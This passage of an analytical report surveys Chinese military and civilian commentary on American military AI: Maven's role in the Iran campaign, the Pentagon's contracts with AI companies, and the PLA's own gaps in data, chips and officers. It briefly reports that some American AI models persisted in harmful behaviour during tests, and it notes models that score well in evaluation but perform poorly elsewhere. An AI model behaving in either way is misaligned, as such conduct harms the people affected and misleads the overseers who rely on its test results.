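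State television was blunter in August, when CCTV News's *美军AI系统被指致伊朗小学遭袭 日本仍计划引入引争议* (2026) ("US military AI system blamed for attack on Iranian school, yet Japan still plans to adopt it") told viewers that badly outdated American data had led Maven to plan the school as a target. The report argued against a Japanese purchase, so CCTV had a reason to stress Maven's failure. Li and Ji, by contrast, were writing to persuade Chinese officers to adopt such systems. The defence ministry's spokesmen have criticised American AI on ethical grounds.

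PLA authors have addressed the cause of the disaster, even where they don't describe the disaster itself. Graham found writers at the Academy of Military Sciences who note that old or deceptive data undermines AI-assisted targeting. They see this mainly as a military weakness, because bad data spoils a force's own strikes and an enemy can use false data to disrupt them.

Li and Ji say equally little about how the war went. They describe an American system called AMORPHOUS that coordinated different types of drones over Iran, but they don't say whether the campaign achieved its aims. PLA Daily's April commentary came too early to consider the exhausted target list or the fighting in November. The outcome was a main subject for civilian scholars. The April symposium in Modern International Relations, a Beijing journal, described the war as far beyond American and Israeli control and said it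 had broken the "myth" of American military power. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged in July that China now better understood the limits of American intervention and deterrence. The civilian view doesn't contradict the PLA's, because American forces can find and hit targets faster than ever and still not achieve their aims. But an officer who read only the PLA articles on AI would get a more favorable impression of what the technology had achieved.

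### How much did AI contribute?

Much of the evidence that AI made a large difference comes from people with reasons to praise it. Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Stanley gave his account of Maven at Palantir's conference. *馬斯克 Grok AI 助美軍對伊朗精準打擊 96 小時鎖定 2000 目標* ("Musk's Grok AI helps US forces lock onto 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours") (Yeh, 2026) reports that Stanley later credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping Maven strike more than 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He did so in a sworn statement that the Justice Department was using to argue against the closure of an xAI data centre.

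Independent analysts agree that the pace was new. RUSI reports that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and says AI seems to have made this possible. Maven contains many tools, which separately track objects, match weapons to targets or estimate harm to civilians, and each automates its task to a different degree. RUSI therefore rejects the idea that a machine takes in raw data and delivers approved targets. It attributes the Minab strike to faulty data and human carelessness, but adds that AI tools were almost certainly involved at some point. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also finds that human judgement is still central to targeting.

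The best-known figure for the savings comes from a demonstration several years before the Iran war, in which an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study also suggests that AI had not yet spread evenly through the American armed forces. It proposes using AI to resupply artillery with ammunition and to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties. The main obstacle in both cases is data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Zhang Xicheng complained of much the same problem in the PLA in his November essay. Outside targeting, the American lead in AI planning may therefore be narrower than PLA Daily's phrase "entire cycle" suggests.

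The benefits went beyond choosing targets. In May the head of US Air Force special operations told the Senate that an AI tool had helped drones and crewed aircraft avoid Iranian threats from the first day (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

No public study separates AI's effect from that of plentiful aircraft, guided weapons and years of planning. The number of targets measures activity, not success. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether AI tools are making things better or worse if nobody checks the effects of the operations that use them.

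### What does Iran show about a war with China?

Iran was in some ways an easy opponent for a targeting system. Xinmin Weekly, a civilian magazine in Shanghai, pointed out in May that Iran's crewed fighters were mostly old F-14s, MiG-29s and Su-24s. They could not challenge the complete American and Israeli control of the air. The magazine also judged Iran's intelligence processing and coordination between services to be far behind. American drones could therefore keep watching and steadily supply Maven with new data, and American aircraft could keep coming back to act on it.

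China has modern fighters and missile defences, and it has spent decades preparing to keep American forces at a distance. The Americans would lose some of the sensors that feed Maven and some of the aircraft that carry out its plans in a war with China. The PLA would also try to jam or deceive the rest. PLA Daily's call for "anti-AI" methods implies that its author thought this kind of kill chain could be broken.

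Yuan, Ye and Qin address the problem most directly, although they don't name Iran. They write that a military can hardly obtain large amounts of real, detailed data about its opponent in peacetime. It gets such data only once fighting begins and the enemy reveals its equipment and hidden tactics. They also think that when opponents are close in strength, neither can easily win quickly. If they are right, the first day over Iran is a poor guide to the first day of a war with China. The Americans would start with less data about China than they had about Iran, and the war would probably last long enough for both sides to adapt.

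Kuang's argument about preparation supports a similar conclusion but gives the PLA more reason to worry. The Americans and Israelis had years to study Iran, and the Americans have also had years to study China, though outsiders can't tell how good their intelligence on China is. The software's ability to combine data and compare plans also doesn't depend on weak air defences, so the PLA can't assume that stronger defences would remove this part of the American advantage.

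The targets in a war over Taiwan would be different too. The American campaign in Iran hit many fixed or slow-changing sites, such as factories and command posts, but in a Taiwan war American forces would have to find ships crossing the strait and missile launchers that move after firing. Old location records are useless for hitting moving targets, so success would depend much more on live sensors and working communications, both of which the PLA would be attacking.

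The Iran war may be a closer model for a war in which China is the attacker. Taiwan is small and close to China, and the PLA has had decades to map its bases, ports and command posts, as Kuang recommends. The locations of American bases in the region are also known, and Graham found Chinese analysts who noted how vulnerable such bases had been to Iran. The PLA would still have to fight through defences that Iran never had, and the United States might help Taiwan. But PLA officers who want their own Maven could reasonably learn more from the American attack than from Iran's attempts to stop it.

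## How do they read the Pentagon's partnerships with leading AI companies?

Private companies made much of the software that American forces used over Iran, including Maven and the Claude model inside it. Some Chinese writers conclude that the United States can now move civilian research quickly into its armed forces. Others conclude that the American state will override any company that tries to put ethical limits on the use of the company's technology, or that the Pentagon's quarrels with its suppliers and its dependence on them are weaknesses.

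PLA authors mostly write about the partnerships as a fast way to bring commercial AI into the military. Journalists, academics and bloggers have written far more than the PLA about the companies themselves. They also wrote most of the known commentary on ethics and disputes, so it is poor evidence of what PLA officers think.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In 2018, after critics including many of its own employees had attacked its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally recognised norms. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, and the next day the military commentary account Junzhengping published a short reply. Geopolitechs' *Google's Removal of the "AI Weapons Ban" Is an Extremely Dangerous Signal* translates the post and notes that PLA Daily originally set up the account.

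Junzhengping pointed out that Google runs the world's largest search engine, digital map service and mobile operating system, and has some of the best AI. It argued that a company with so much data and technology "could pose immeasurable risks to the world", whether it acted on purpose or because others with ulterior motives pushed it. Junzhengping ended the post by advising "the relevant parties in the United States" not to open Pandora's box out of selfishness or a desire for dominance.

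Few PLA texts judge an American AI company so directly, but this post has almost no military content. It names no weapon or Pentagon programme, doesn't explain what Google could now do for the American armed forces that other companies couldn't, and contains no recommendations for the PLA. It also leaves open whether Google acted freely, and therefore who controls American AI. China's antitrust authorities had opened a review of Google earlier the same week, so the company was already a target.

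### The prototype contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for important national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to build military prototypes of their most advanced models for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. OpenAI's contract was worth up to $200 million.

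In the Chinese business press, TMTPost's *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot to Defense* argued that the technology giants' growing dependence on government showed how AI had changed from a purely commercial business into "a core element of national security". TMTPost is a civilian outlet, and it is hard to find a PLA article about OpenAI's contract or about Anduril, a young American company that makes autonomous weapons. Such articles may well exist, since the PLA publishes many specialist journals and foreign readers have studied only some of them.

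Chinese media covered the OpenAI contract again in September 2026, when *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, but in an expanded version of the contract, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", which would turn down as few military instructions as possible.

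The Chinese news portal ifeng covered the ensuing dispute in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) ("Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI for a special AI with the 'lowest refusal rate' for military orders"). OpenAI said the document was an early draft, and that it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to delete it. The Pentagon said no current contract contained the phrase. But the lawsuit covered only final contracts, and a government lawyer had confirmed that the document was in force, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Ifeng's headline mentioned only the Pentagon's request, but the article reported both denials and added no opinion.

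### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the American military's classified networks. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In late February 2026 he summoned the company and demanded that it give way, but it refused. President Trump then barred it from federal contracts, and Hegseth moved to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation Washington had previously reserved for companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei.

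OpenAI took its place and described the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated 28 February, the day the United States attacked Iran. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the defence department.) Two days after that date, the company added a passage ruling out the use of its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

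Many Chinese commentators enjoyed Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* explains that the company had banned Chinese-controlled firms from using its models and lobbied for tighter limits on China's access to computing power. On the day of the Pentagon meeting, it had also accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of industrial-scale "distillation", or training their own models on Claude's answers. Chinese outlets replied that Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's data without permission and was accusing others of theft it had committed itself. The technology site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic was using the China threat to win its contract dispute.

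The more serious commentary drew lessons about the American state from the dispute. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of official, semi-official and social media, found several writers who thought American AI companies had brought the problem on themselves. The companies had told Washington that their technology was vital to national security, hoping for contracts and favourable rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. These writers reasoned that a government that believes such claims will naturally want to control the technology. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that national security had become "a political tool" for making companies serve the government's interests.

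Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the nationalist site Guancha, was fairer to Anthropic. It argued that Amodei's main worry was powerful AI in anyone's hands, which would explain why he opposed both Chinese distillation and unlimited use by the American military. But it also said the company had helped build the American case for technological competition with China.

Jiang Tianjiao, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, largely agreed with the limits Anthropic wanted. In an interview with the state newspaper China Daily, published in Chinese as *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* ("Jiang Tianjiao on Anthropic and the risks and governance of military AI") (Yang, 2026), he said that large language models were not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He also thought the American drive could set off an arms race, and wanted the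 major powers to agree on red lines. China Daily published the same message in English, as *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, for the foreign readers who are its main audience.

None of these writers speaks for the PLA, and neither survey quotes a PLA outlet on the dispute. The defence ministry's spokesman has warned that unrestrained American military AI could lead to a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*.

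ChinaTalk does quote one author who may be a military scholar. In February 2025, Zhu Qichao wrote in People's Daily about autonomous weapons, the subject of one of Anthropic's two limits. He asked who should answer for a machine's mistake when its decisions depend on human design but can go beyond what its designers intended. ChinaTalk calls him a Peking University professor, but a strategist of the same name has long published from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. If they are the same man, a military scholar was treating this question as open a year before the dispute.

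### Eight suppliers and a portal

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Pentagon later added Oracle as the eighth. Martin (2026) highlights Anthropic's absence in the title of *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

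Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and that the Pentagon looked for several after one partner would not work the way it wanted. It chose Nvidia and Reflection partly because they make open models, which users can download and run themselves, and Michael wanted an American alternative to China's.

The most detailed Chinese analysis is a civilian one, Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), by Zhang Aoran. It argues that the agreements changed who sets the limits on military AI. When the Pentagon had one supplier, that company could threaten to withhold its model. With eight, the military can turn to another, so the real limits come from government contracts, rules on classified networks and the needs of an operation. Zhang's example is Google's reported contract, which allows "any lawful government purpose".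 Under its terms, Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but Google has no veto over the government's lawful decisions.

Zhang also discusses GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for generative AI. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and setting up hundreds of thousands of AI agents.

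The portal is less warlike than those numbers suggest. In September, ifeng's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026) ("Pentagon deploys custom ChatGPT and Grok assistants") reported that the Pentagon had added versions of both models for everyday unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil was for reading and writing long documents and planning logistics, and the Grok version was for research and tracking supplies. The rules forbade using either in combat or targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief said Grok had helped Maven strike targets in Iran, so the restriction evidently applied only to the portal's version.

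PLA writers know about the portal. Li and Ji named it in their October essay, but they were interested in how the American military had connected its systems and did not discuss the companies' principles.

### The fast channel

PLA Daily carried another article on the subject the same day, 12 October. China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (2026) ("The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"), by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, reports that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March and wanted the change completed within the fiscal year. Zhang and Li take this to mean that an experimental tool has become standing infrastructure for joint command. They credit Maven's growth to repeated revision and use in war.

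The article gives three examples from foreign media reports, which it readily accepts. During the war in Ukraine, the American military reportedly combined reconnaissance data, removed sensitive details and gave its allies the positions of Russian artillery, supplies and command posts, improving the algorithms as it went. Maven supported the raid in Venezuela in January 2026, where military and civilian targets were close together in a city. In Iran, it sorted through more than a thousand important targets and shortened the kill chain to minutes.

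Zhang and Li mention Palantir once, as Maven's contractor. They list several weaknesses in Maven, including poorer recognition under jamming or camouflage, the danger of storing so much classified data together, commanders overloaded with information, and allied data laws that make sharing fragile. They don't list dependence on Palantir, even though a company built the system they call permanent infrastructure. Their article focuses on what Maven does and where it fails. The article is short, so the omission doesn't prove that they consider the dependence harmless.

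Zhang Aoran's Fudan analysis is more explicit about why companies matter. The American military used to develop AI through separate projects, such as image recognition and drone control. Now it connects commercial models, cloud computing and its own operational data on classified networks. When a company improves its model, the military can get the improvement without starting a new weapons project. Zhang contrasts this with China's heavier reliance on state planning, military-civil fusion and central procurement. He warns against describing the competition as one country's absolute leadership, and he doesn't claim that the American arrangement has won.

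Private investors also fund American military technology. In October 2026 the Global Times translated an article by Mark Urban of the London Times about a book by the journalist Sharon Weinberger, who describes a new "Silicon Valley industrial complex". In her account, technology companies develop weapons with investors' money, avoid slow government procurement and keep the intellectual property. One start-up, Mach Industries, had raised $185 million from private investors but held only $1.5 million in Pentagon research contracts when Weinberger finished writing. Urban concludes that when such ventures fail, Wall Street bears most of the loss and the Pentagon has spent little. This is a British view that the Global Times chose to print, but Chinese readers could see in it an advantage that state-owned defence firms would find hard to copy.

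### Can an American company refuse?

TMTPost took the Anthropic dispute as proof that idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics are bound to end up under "the wheels of power". Many of the commentators in the Atlantic Council's survey agreed, reasoning that modern war needs AI for intelligence and targeting, so a company may decide whether to work with the military but cannot tell it how to use the product.

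Some of them also pointed to a change in Anthropic's safety policy that same February, when the company dropped a commitment to pause training new models if their abilities crossed certain danger thresholds. This only weakly supports their argument because the commitment concerned how Anthropic trained its models. The company refused to allow the two military uses that Hegseth wanted, and lost its contracts as a result.

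Later events make the state look less powerful than these commentators expected. By July, ifeng's *消息称美机构采用Anthropic Mythos模型对政府软件开展安全审计* (2026) ("US agency said to use Anthropic's Mythos to audit government software") had reported that a judge halted the supply-chain designation in March. It also described an American cyber defence agency using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, to search government code for flaws. The National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, had been using the model since April.

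The Pentagon kept trying to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July the air force told many of its biggest contractors to strip the company's software from weapons and control systems by 1 September, but within a month told them to disregard the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency had argued for Mythos because finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

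Contracts with the other companies don't clearly settle the question either. According to Toh and Mullins, the newer agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control. But AP's source said that one of the companies that signed in May obtained language requiring human oversight of missions in which its AI acts with some autonomy. If its account is true, OpenAI also got the Pentagon to drop the "minimal refusal" clause. American companies can apparently still bargain over the terms, but they may lose the work if they hold out. Neither the public nor Chinese analysts can check how the military applies the terms on a classified network.

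### Quarrels and dependence as weaknesses

Many Chinese civilians focused on the quarrel itself. ChinaTalk found that the most common view in China was that the American system was unstable and that Washington and Silicon Valley no longer trusted each other. The Paper, a state-affiliated news site, reported that more than 550 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. TMTPost predicted that the alliance between government and the technology industry would end altogether. That prediction looks badly wrong, since seven companies signed up for classified work two months later.

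The argument about dependence has held up better. In the Global Times translation of his article, Urban writes that people in defence and intelligence worry about the military's growing reliance on Amazon and Oracle for cloud computing. Zhang Aoran likewise writes that commercial AI is changing how the American military depends on companies for models, computing power and cloud services. Having eight suppliers helps if one refuses to cooperate, but it helps less if the military has already built that company's model into its working systems, as the trouble removing Claude shows.

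In June 2026, Zhao wrote on a Chinese financial site that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly classified American systems within hours (*数小时揪出美情报系统漏洞！Anthropic的“Mythos”模型展现强大网络攻防能力*, "Flaws in US intelligence systems found within hours: Anthropic's Mythos model shows powerful cyber abilities"). An American official cautioned that finding a weakness in that time was not the same as breaking in. The same month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied by cutting off every customer. More than a hundred security experts and industry leaders protested in a letter, adding that other models, including open ones, could do much of the same work.

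Zhao's article dwells on this friction between the company and the government but doesn't discuss what Mythos could do to Chinese networks. According to the August account of the Pentagon's feuds, American officials were already testing whether the model could help them hack into highly protected foreign networks. A Chinese officer would have more reason to worry about those tests than to welcome the dispute over who could use Fable.

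The known Chinese writing on Mythos is civilian too, but military outlets did follow the wider policy. In June, China Military Online reported on Trump's executive order on advanced AI, which came ten days before the ban on foreign users and set up a voluntary scheme for the government to review the most advanced models before release. The report's picture captions describe an American unmanned fighter, an unmanned ship and self-driving army vehicles, so its editors evidently saw the order as military news. In August, the outlet reported that some American AI models had persisted in harmful behaviour during tests. Neither report argues that quarrels with companies will slow the American military down, and so far that argument comes only from civilian authors.

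### China asks the same of its own companies

Chinese criticism of these partnerships also applies to military-civil fusion, the party's policy of linking civilian and military science and industry, which is meant to give the PLA the same kind of access. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. The PLA already buys AI from Chinese companies, and its researchers have even used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, as Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*.

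Junzhengping didn't address this reply. In its post about Google, it called responsible use of AI a global consensus and said that "tech for good" must be more than a slogan, but it mentioned no Chinese company. If it is dangerous for a company with vast data and advanced AI to work on weapons, the same is true of such a company in China.

Civilian commentators were often more candid. ChinaTalk found many who thought China had settled the matter years ago by never pretending that a commercial AI company could limit military use. They saw the United States reaching the same position messily and in public. Their view is consistent and lets them accuse Washington of hypocrisy, but someone who thinks no company should be able to refuse the state can hardly object on moral grounds that Google now works on weapons.

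Washington has long warned foreign customers against Chinese technology because Beijing can compel companies to hand over data. The Atlantic Council reports that other Chinese analysts now ask why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access too. It considers this a real contradiction in the American position, but notes that Beijing benefits from making American AI governance look chaotic. The comparison leaves out a large difference, though. Anthropic refused publicly and won at least a temporary victory in court, and hundreds of employees at rival companies supported it. A user of a Taiwanese forum made the same point by asking whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the PLA how it could use his model.

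Hsieh Pei-Shiue, of a Taiwanese defence research institute, thinks this difference gives China a military advantage. He argues that ethical limits restrain companies and politicians only in democracies, and compares them to the treaty that kept the United States from building intermediate-range missiles while China, which never joined, built many. But being able to compel a company doesn't ensure that its model is good or that troops get it quickly. Zhang Aoran cites an American study of 2,857 PLA contract awards for AI from 2023 and 2024, which found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes were still important suppliers, even as newer companies won more of the work.

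## How far behind the United States do they think the PLA is?

Most Chinese defence analysts who compare the two militaries think the United States is ahead in AI, but they rarely say by how much. They mainly write about what the PLA lacks, such as combat data or officers who understand the software, and many of their complaints don't mention the Americans. Some of these shortfalls are areas where the United States is ahead, while others are problems that every military has.

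The party admits that the PLA lags in general. The slogan "two big gaps", in use since 2013, refers to the gap between the PLA's modernisation and the needs of national security, and the gap between the PLA and the world's advanced militaries. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, reports that the slogan had appeared in 78 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018. It isn't about AI, but an officer who writes that the PLA is behind is repeating the official line.

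### Two readings of the journals

Bresnick gives the fullest account of the complaints as they stood in 2022. He searched a Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability", read 130 of them in full, and logged every worry and recommendation in the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of these authors believed that the United States was ahead in the military use of AI, and several pointed to American tests that had been in the news. The most pessimistic, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, a civilian institution, wrote that "military intelligence" (meaning military AI, not spying) "in China is still in its infancy" compared with other military powers. Bresnick suspects that they overstated how far behind China was.

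Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they can't show how common optimism was. He also counted recommendations as evidence of shortfalls, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That inference is reasonable, but some authors who call for better sensors may think the current ones are fairly good.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, covers a later period. It draws on more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals, some run by PLA universities and others popular with PLA researchers. Wang and colleagues started with a few journals and added others as they found them. They also went through the publications of the intelligence science faculty at the National University of Defense Technology,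 and searched PLA Daily and state television by keyword. For some articles they could get only an abstract. They couldn't tell which articles were important, since most were too new for other researchers to have cited them.

They list three problems that the PLA must fix, according to its own literature: inadequate data and algorithms, decision-makers who don't understand AI well, and new vulnerabilities from AI that an enemy could exploit. Bresnick's longer list includes sensors, standards and testing. This difference doesn't mean the PLA solved those problems between 2022 and 2024, because the two studies used different journals and addressed different questions.

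### Combat data

China last fought a major campaign in 1979, against Vietnam. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites worry that the PLA therefore lacks proper combat data for training intelligent weapons. Its exercises provide some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of a war, so a system trained on that data may behave differently in battle. Simulations are slow and expensive. Some writers say even a real war would produce messy data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded.

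Other data problems are more mundane. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy write that the military still records some data on paper and seldom digitises it, so other units can't use it to train their systems. Other authors complain that the PLA keeps poor track of its data.

The RAND study by Wang and colleagues found that researchers still lacked real data for complex air combat and for underwater operations, where sensors detect little and few datasets exist. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised a new article in China Military Science by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wrote that the PLA must gather enormous amounts of combat data if it wants advanced capabilities. Zhu's rank and the journal's standing make this better evidence than another engineer's paper would be.

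American forces have fought far more often than the PLA, most recently over Iran, so they presumably have a lead in combat data. That lead may matter less in a war with China. Yuan, Ye and Qin argued in PLA Daily that a military gets detailed data about a particular opponent only after the fighting starts, and American data on Iranian air defences is of limited use against Chinese ones.

PLA Daily is also writing more about data quality. Lim counted nine articles linking AI to training data or its management in 2018, 77 in 2025, and 71 in the first half of 2026. One warning is that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. References to fabricated data rose from six in 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026, and the CMC has warned against "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary rules.

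Lim found no article that connected the two problems. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear in a purge has a reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness. If he does, software trained on his reports will learn false information. Lim acknowledges that PLA authors may see the connection but be unable to publish it. The danger is greatest for decision-support systems, which rely on reports about supplies, personnel and readiness. It is smaller for systems that recognise ships in satellite images, because they don't depend on officers' honesty in the same way.

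### Algorithms, chips and computing power

The Chinese analysts Bresnick cites describe AI as "weak", meaning that it can handle narrow tasks with clear boundaries but can't reason about abstract ideas. They write that it can't tell combatants from non-combatants, that nobody can explain its decisions, and that an enemy can fool it with specially altered inputs. Nearly all of these criticisms concern AI as it stood before 2023, and models have since become much more capable. The criticisms are also about AI in general, so we can learn little from them about an American lead.

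The later research in the RAND study is more practical. PLA-linked researchers were trying to make algorithms work with little data, for example by using models with fewer parameters, fine-tuning on small samples, or correcting for interference in underwater and aerial images. Much of the PLA's difficulty with algorithms therefore comes from a lack of data. Baptista reported that military researchers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help train defence systems, so they evidently thought American models could improve their own. Their use of these models is more convincing evidence of an American lead than a written complaint, because they weren't trying to persuade anyone, but it doesn't show how large the lead was.

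The Chinese papers say surprisingly little about chips. A few of those Bresnick reviewed say that China should make its own semiconductors, and some mention a lack of computing power for combining data from many sensors. Most of the papers in Bresnick's review came out before October 2022, when Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China. The articles in the RAND study came out later, yet Wang and colleagues don't list chips among the main shortfalls they found in them.

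Foreign analysts give chips far more weight. In a commentary for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Bresnick puts dependence on foreign semiconductors first among China's difficulties with military AI. Chinese laboratories also behave as if chips matter, since InternetUA reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia. Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University were among those interested.

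The silence has at least two possible explanations. Authors may avoid a subject that shows how American controls are hurting China, or they may not feel the shortage much, since a program that picks out a ship in an infrared image needs far less computing power than a frontier language model. The published articles don't show which explanation is right.

### Sensors and networks

Sensors are one of the few areas where a Chinese author directly ranks China's products against foreign ones. The vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that the country makes many kinds of sensor, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. He said the industry feared it would become "impossible" to buy the most advanced technology from developed countries. He was also asking for state funding, so he had a reason to overstate the problem. But military authors complain too,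 especially about underwater sensors and the difficulty of telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded seas.

The data then has to reach someone who can use it. Chinese analysts cited by Bresnick say parts of the PLA rely on expensive and fragile data links that can't carry all the video that drones produce. The data often stays on the aircraft or vehicle that collected it because the PLA can't send it to a processing centre in real time. Jamming can cut a drone off from its ground station. Long-range links are very difficult under water and sometimes impossible. A swarm needs more from a network than a single remote-controlled drone does because every drone in it must keep exchanging data with the others.

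Wang and colleagues found that PLA writers rarely admit publicly that their networks are inadequate, but the technical journals are full of work on bandwidth, delays and disruption. They infer that communication remains a significant problem. The inference is sensible but not very strong, because engineers in countries with excellent networks write about bandwidth too.

PLA-affiliated writers in Bresnick's sample don't treat network security as an American strength. They cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are open to intrusion.

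### Standards and testing

Software from one service can work with a weapon from another only if both follow common standards. The writers Bresnick cites say the PLA has too few of these standards, both for data and algorithms and for unmanned boats and submarines. One source says development currently takes place in "scattered and chaotic conditions".

Testing is just as hard. Nobody can try out an autonomous weapon in every situation a war might produce. Tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and the authors know of no good way to measure how intelligent a system is. A drone that works alone may also fail as part of a swarm, so engineers have to test both. PLA Daily has since warned of a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluation and badly elsewhere.

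Bresnick considers weak standards and testing among the most serious threats to the PLA's plans, which depend on linking many systems together. But some of the writers he cites think the Americans have had the same problem. They say the American military put off expanding its unmanned forces because it first had to make its existing systems work together. They see the United States as further along than the PLA in solving this problem, but still struggling with it.

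### Officers and the "five incapables"

The PLA's harshest criticism of its own commanders is the "five incapables" (*wuge buhui*), a slogan from 2015. According to Blasko, it means that "some" officers cannot:

- judge a situation;
- understand what higher authorities intend;
- make operational decisions;
- deploy troops;
- deal with the unexpected.

These are the basics of command, with or without computers. The slogan appeared in 163 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018, and in 2016 the PLA designed a series of 17 large exercises to address the problem. The slogan was still in use in 2023, according to a report covered by the Taipei Times (2023). It is unclear how many officers "some" refers to.

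Blasko, who spent years in China as an American army attaché, rejects the idea that such slogans are meant to deceive foreigners. They appear mostly in Chinese, in material that units study in political training, and none has appeared in the defence white papers China writes for foreign readers. But he cautions in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals* that such self-criticism is subjective and can't be measured. Commanders also use the slogans to justify training, so they have a reason to keep repeating them after the PLA has improved.

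The five incapables predate most of the PLA's writing on AI, but they make its problems with AI worse. An officer who can't judge a situation is likely to have trouble judging a computer's assessment of it. Wang and colleagues cite Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, who thinks the quality of the users decides whether intelligentized operations succeed. Users have to ask the right questions and know the system's limits, and someone has to be accountable, since a model can't be. A PLA Daily article from June 2025 compared new equipment to a violin, which is only as good as its player.

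AI might also make up for weak officers. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, says China is turning to AI war-gaming and prediction as a substitute for combat experience. According to Lim, a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick and two colleagues suggests that Chinese leaders may want decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. PLA Daily, the CMC's newspaper, gives the idea almost no support. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018, and 153 in 2025, that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander.

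PLA officers have also worried for decades about the "peace disease", the bad habits of a force that doesn't expect to fight. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, November 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, takes its title from the term. Zhang Youxia complained in 2009 that the gap with foreign militaries in combat experience was "growing day by day". In Lim's judgement, Zhang and Liu Zhenli were the last men at the top with substantial operational experience, so the investigations of both have made the shortage worse at that level.

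Several senior party texts warn against treating new technology as the measure of a modern military while the PLA still needs people who are both technically competent and politically reliable. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* describes these texts, which include the Central Committee's recommendations for the next five-year plan.

### Concepts or working systems?

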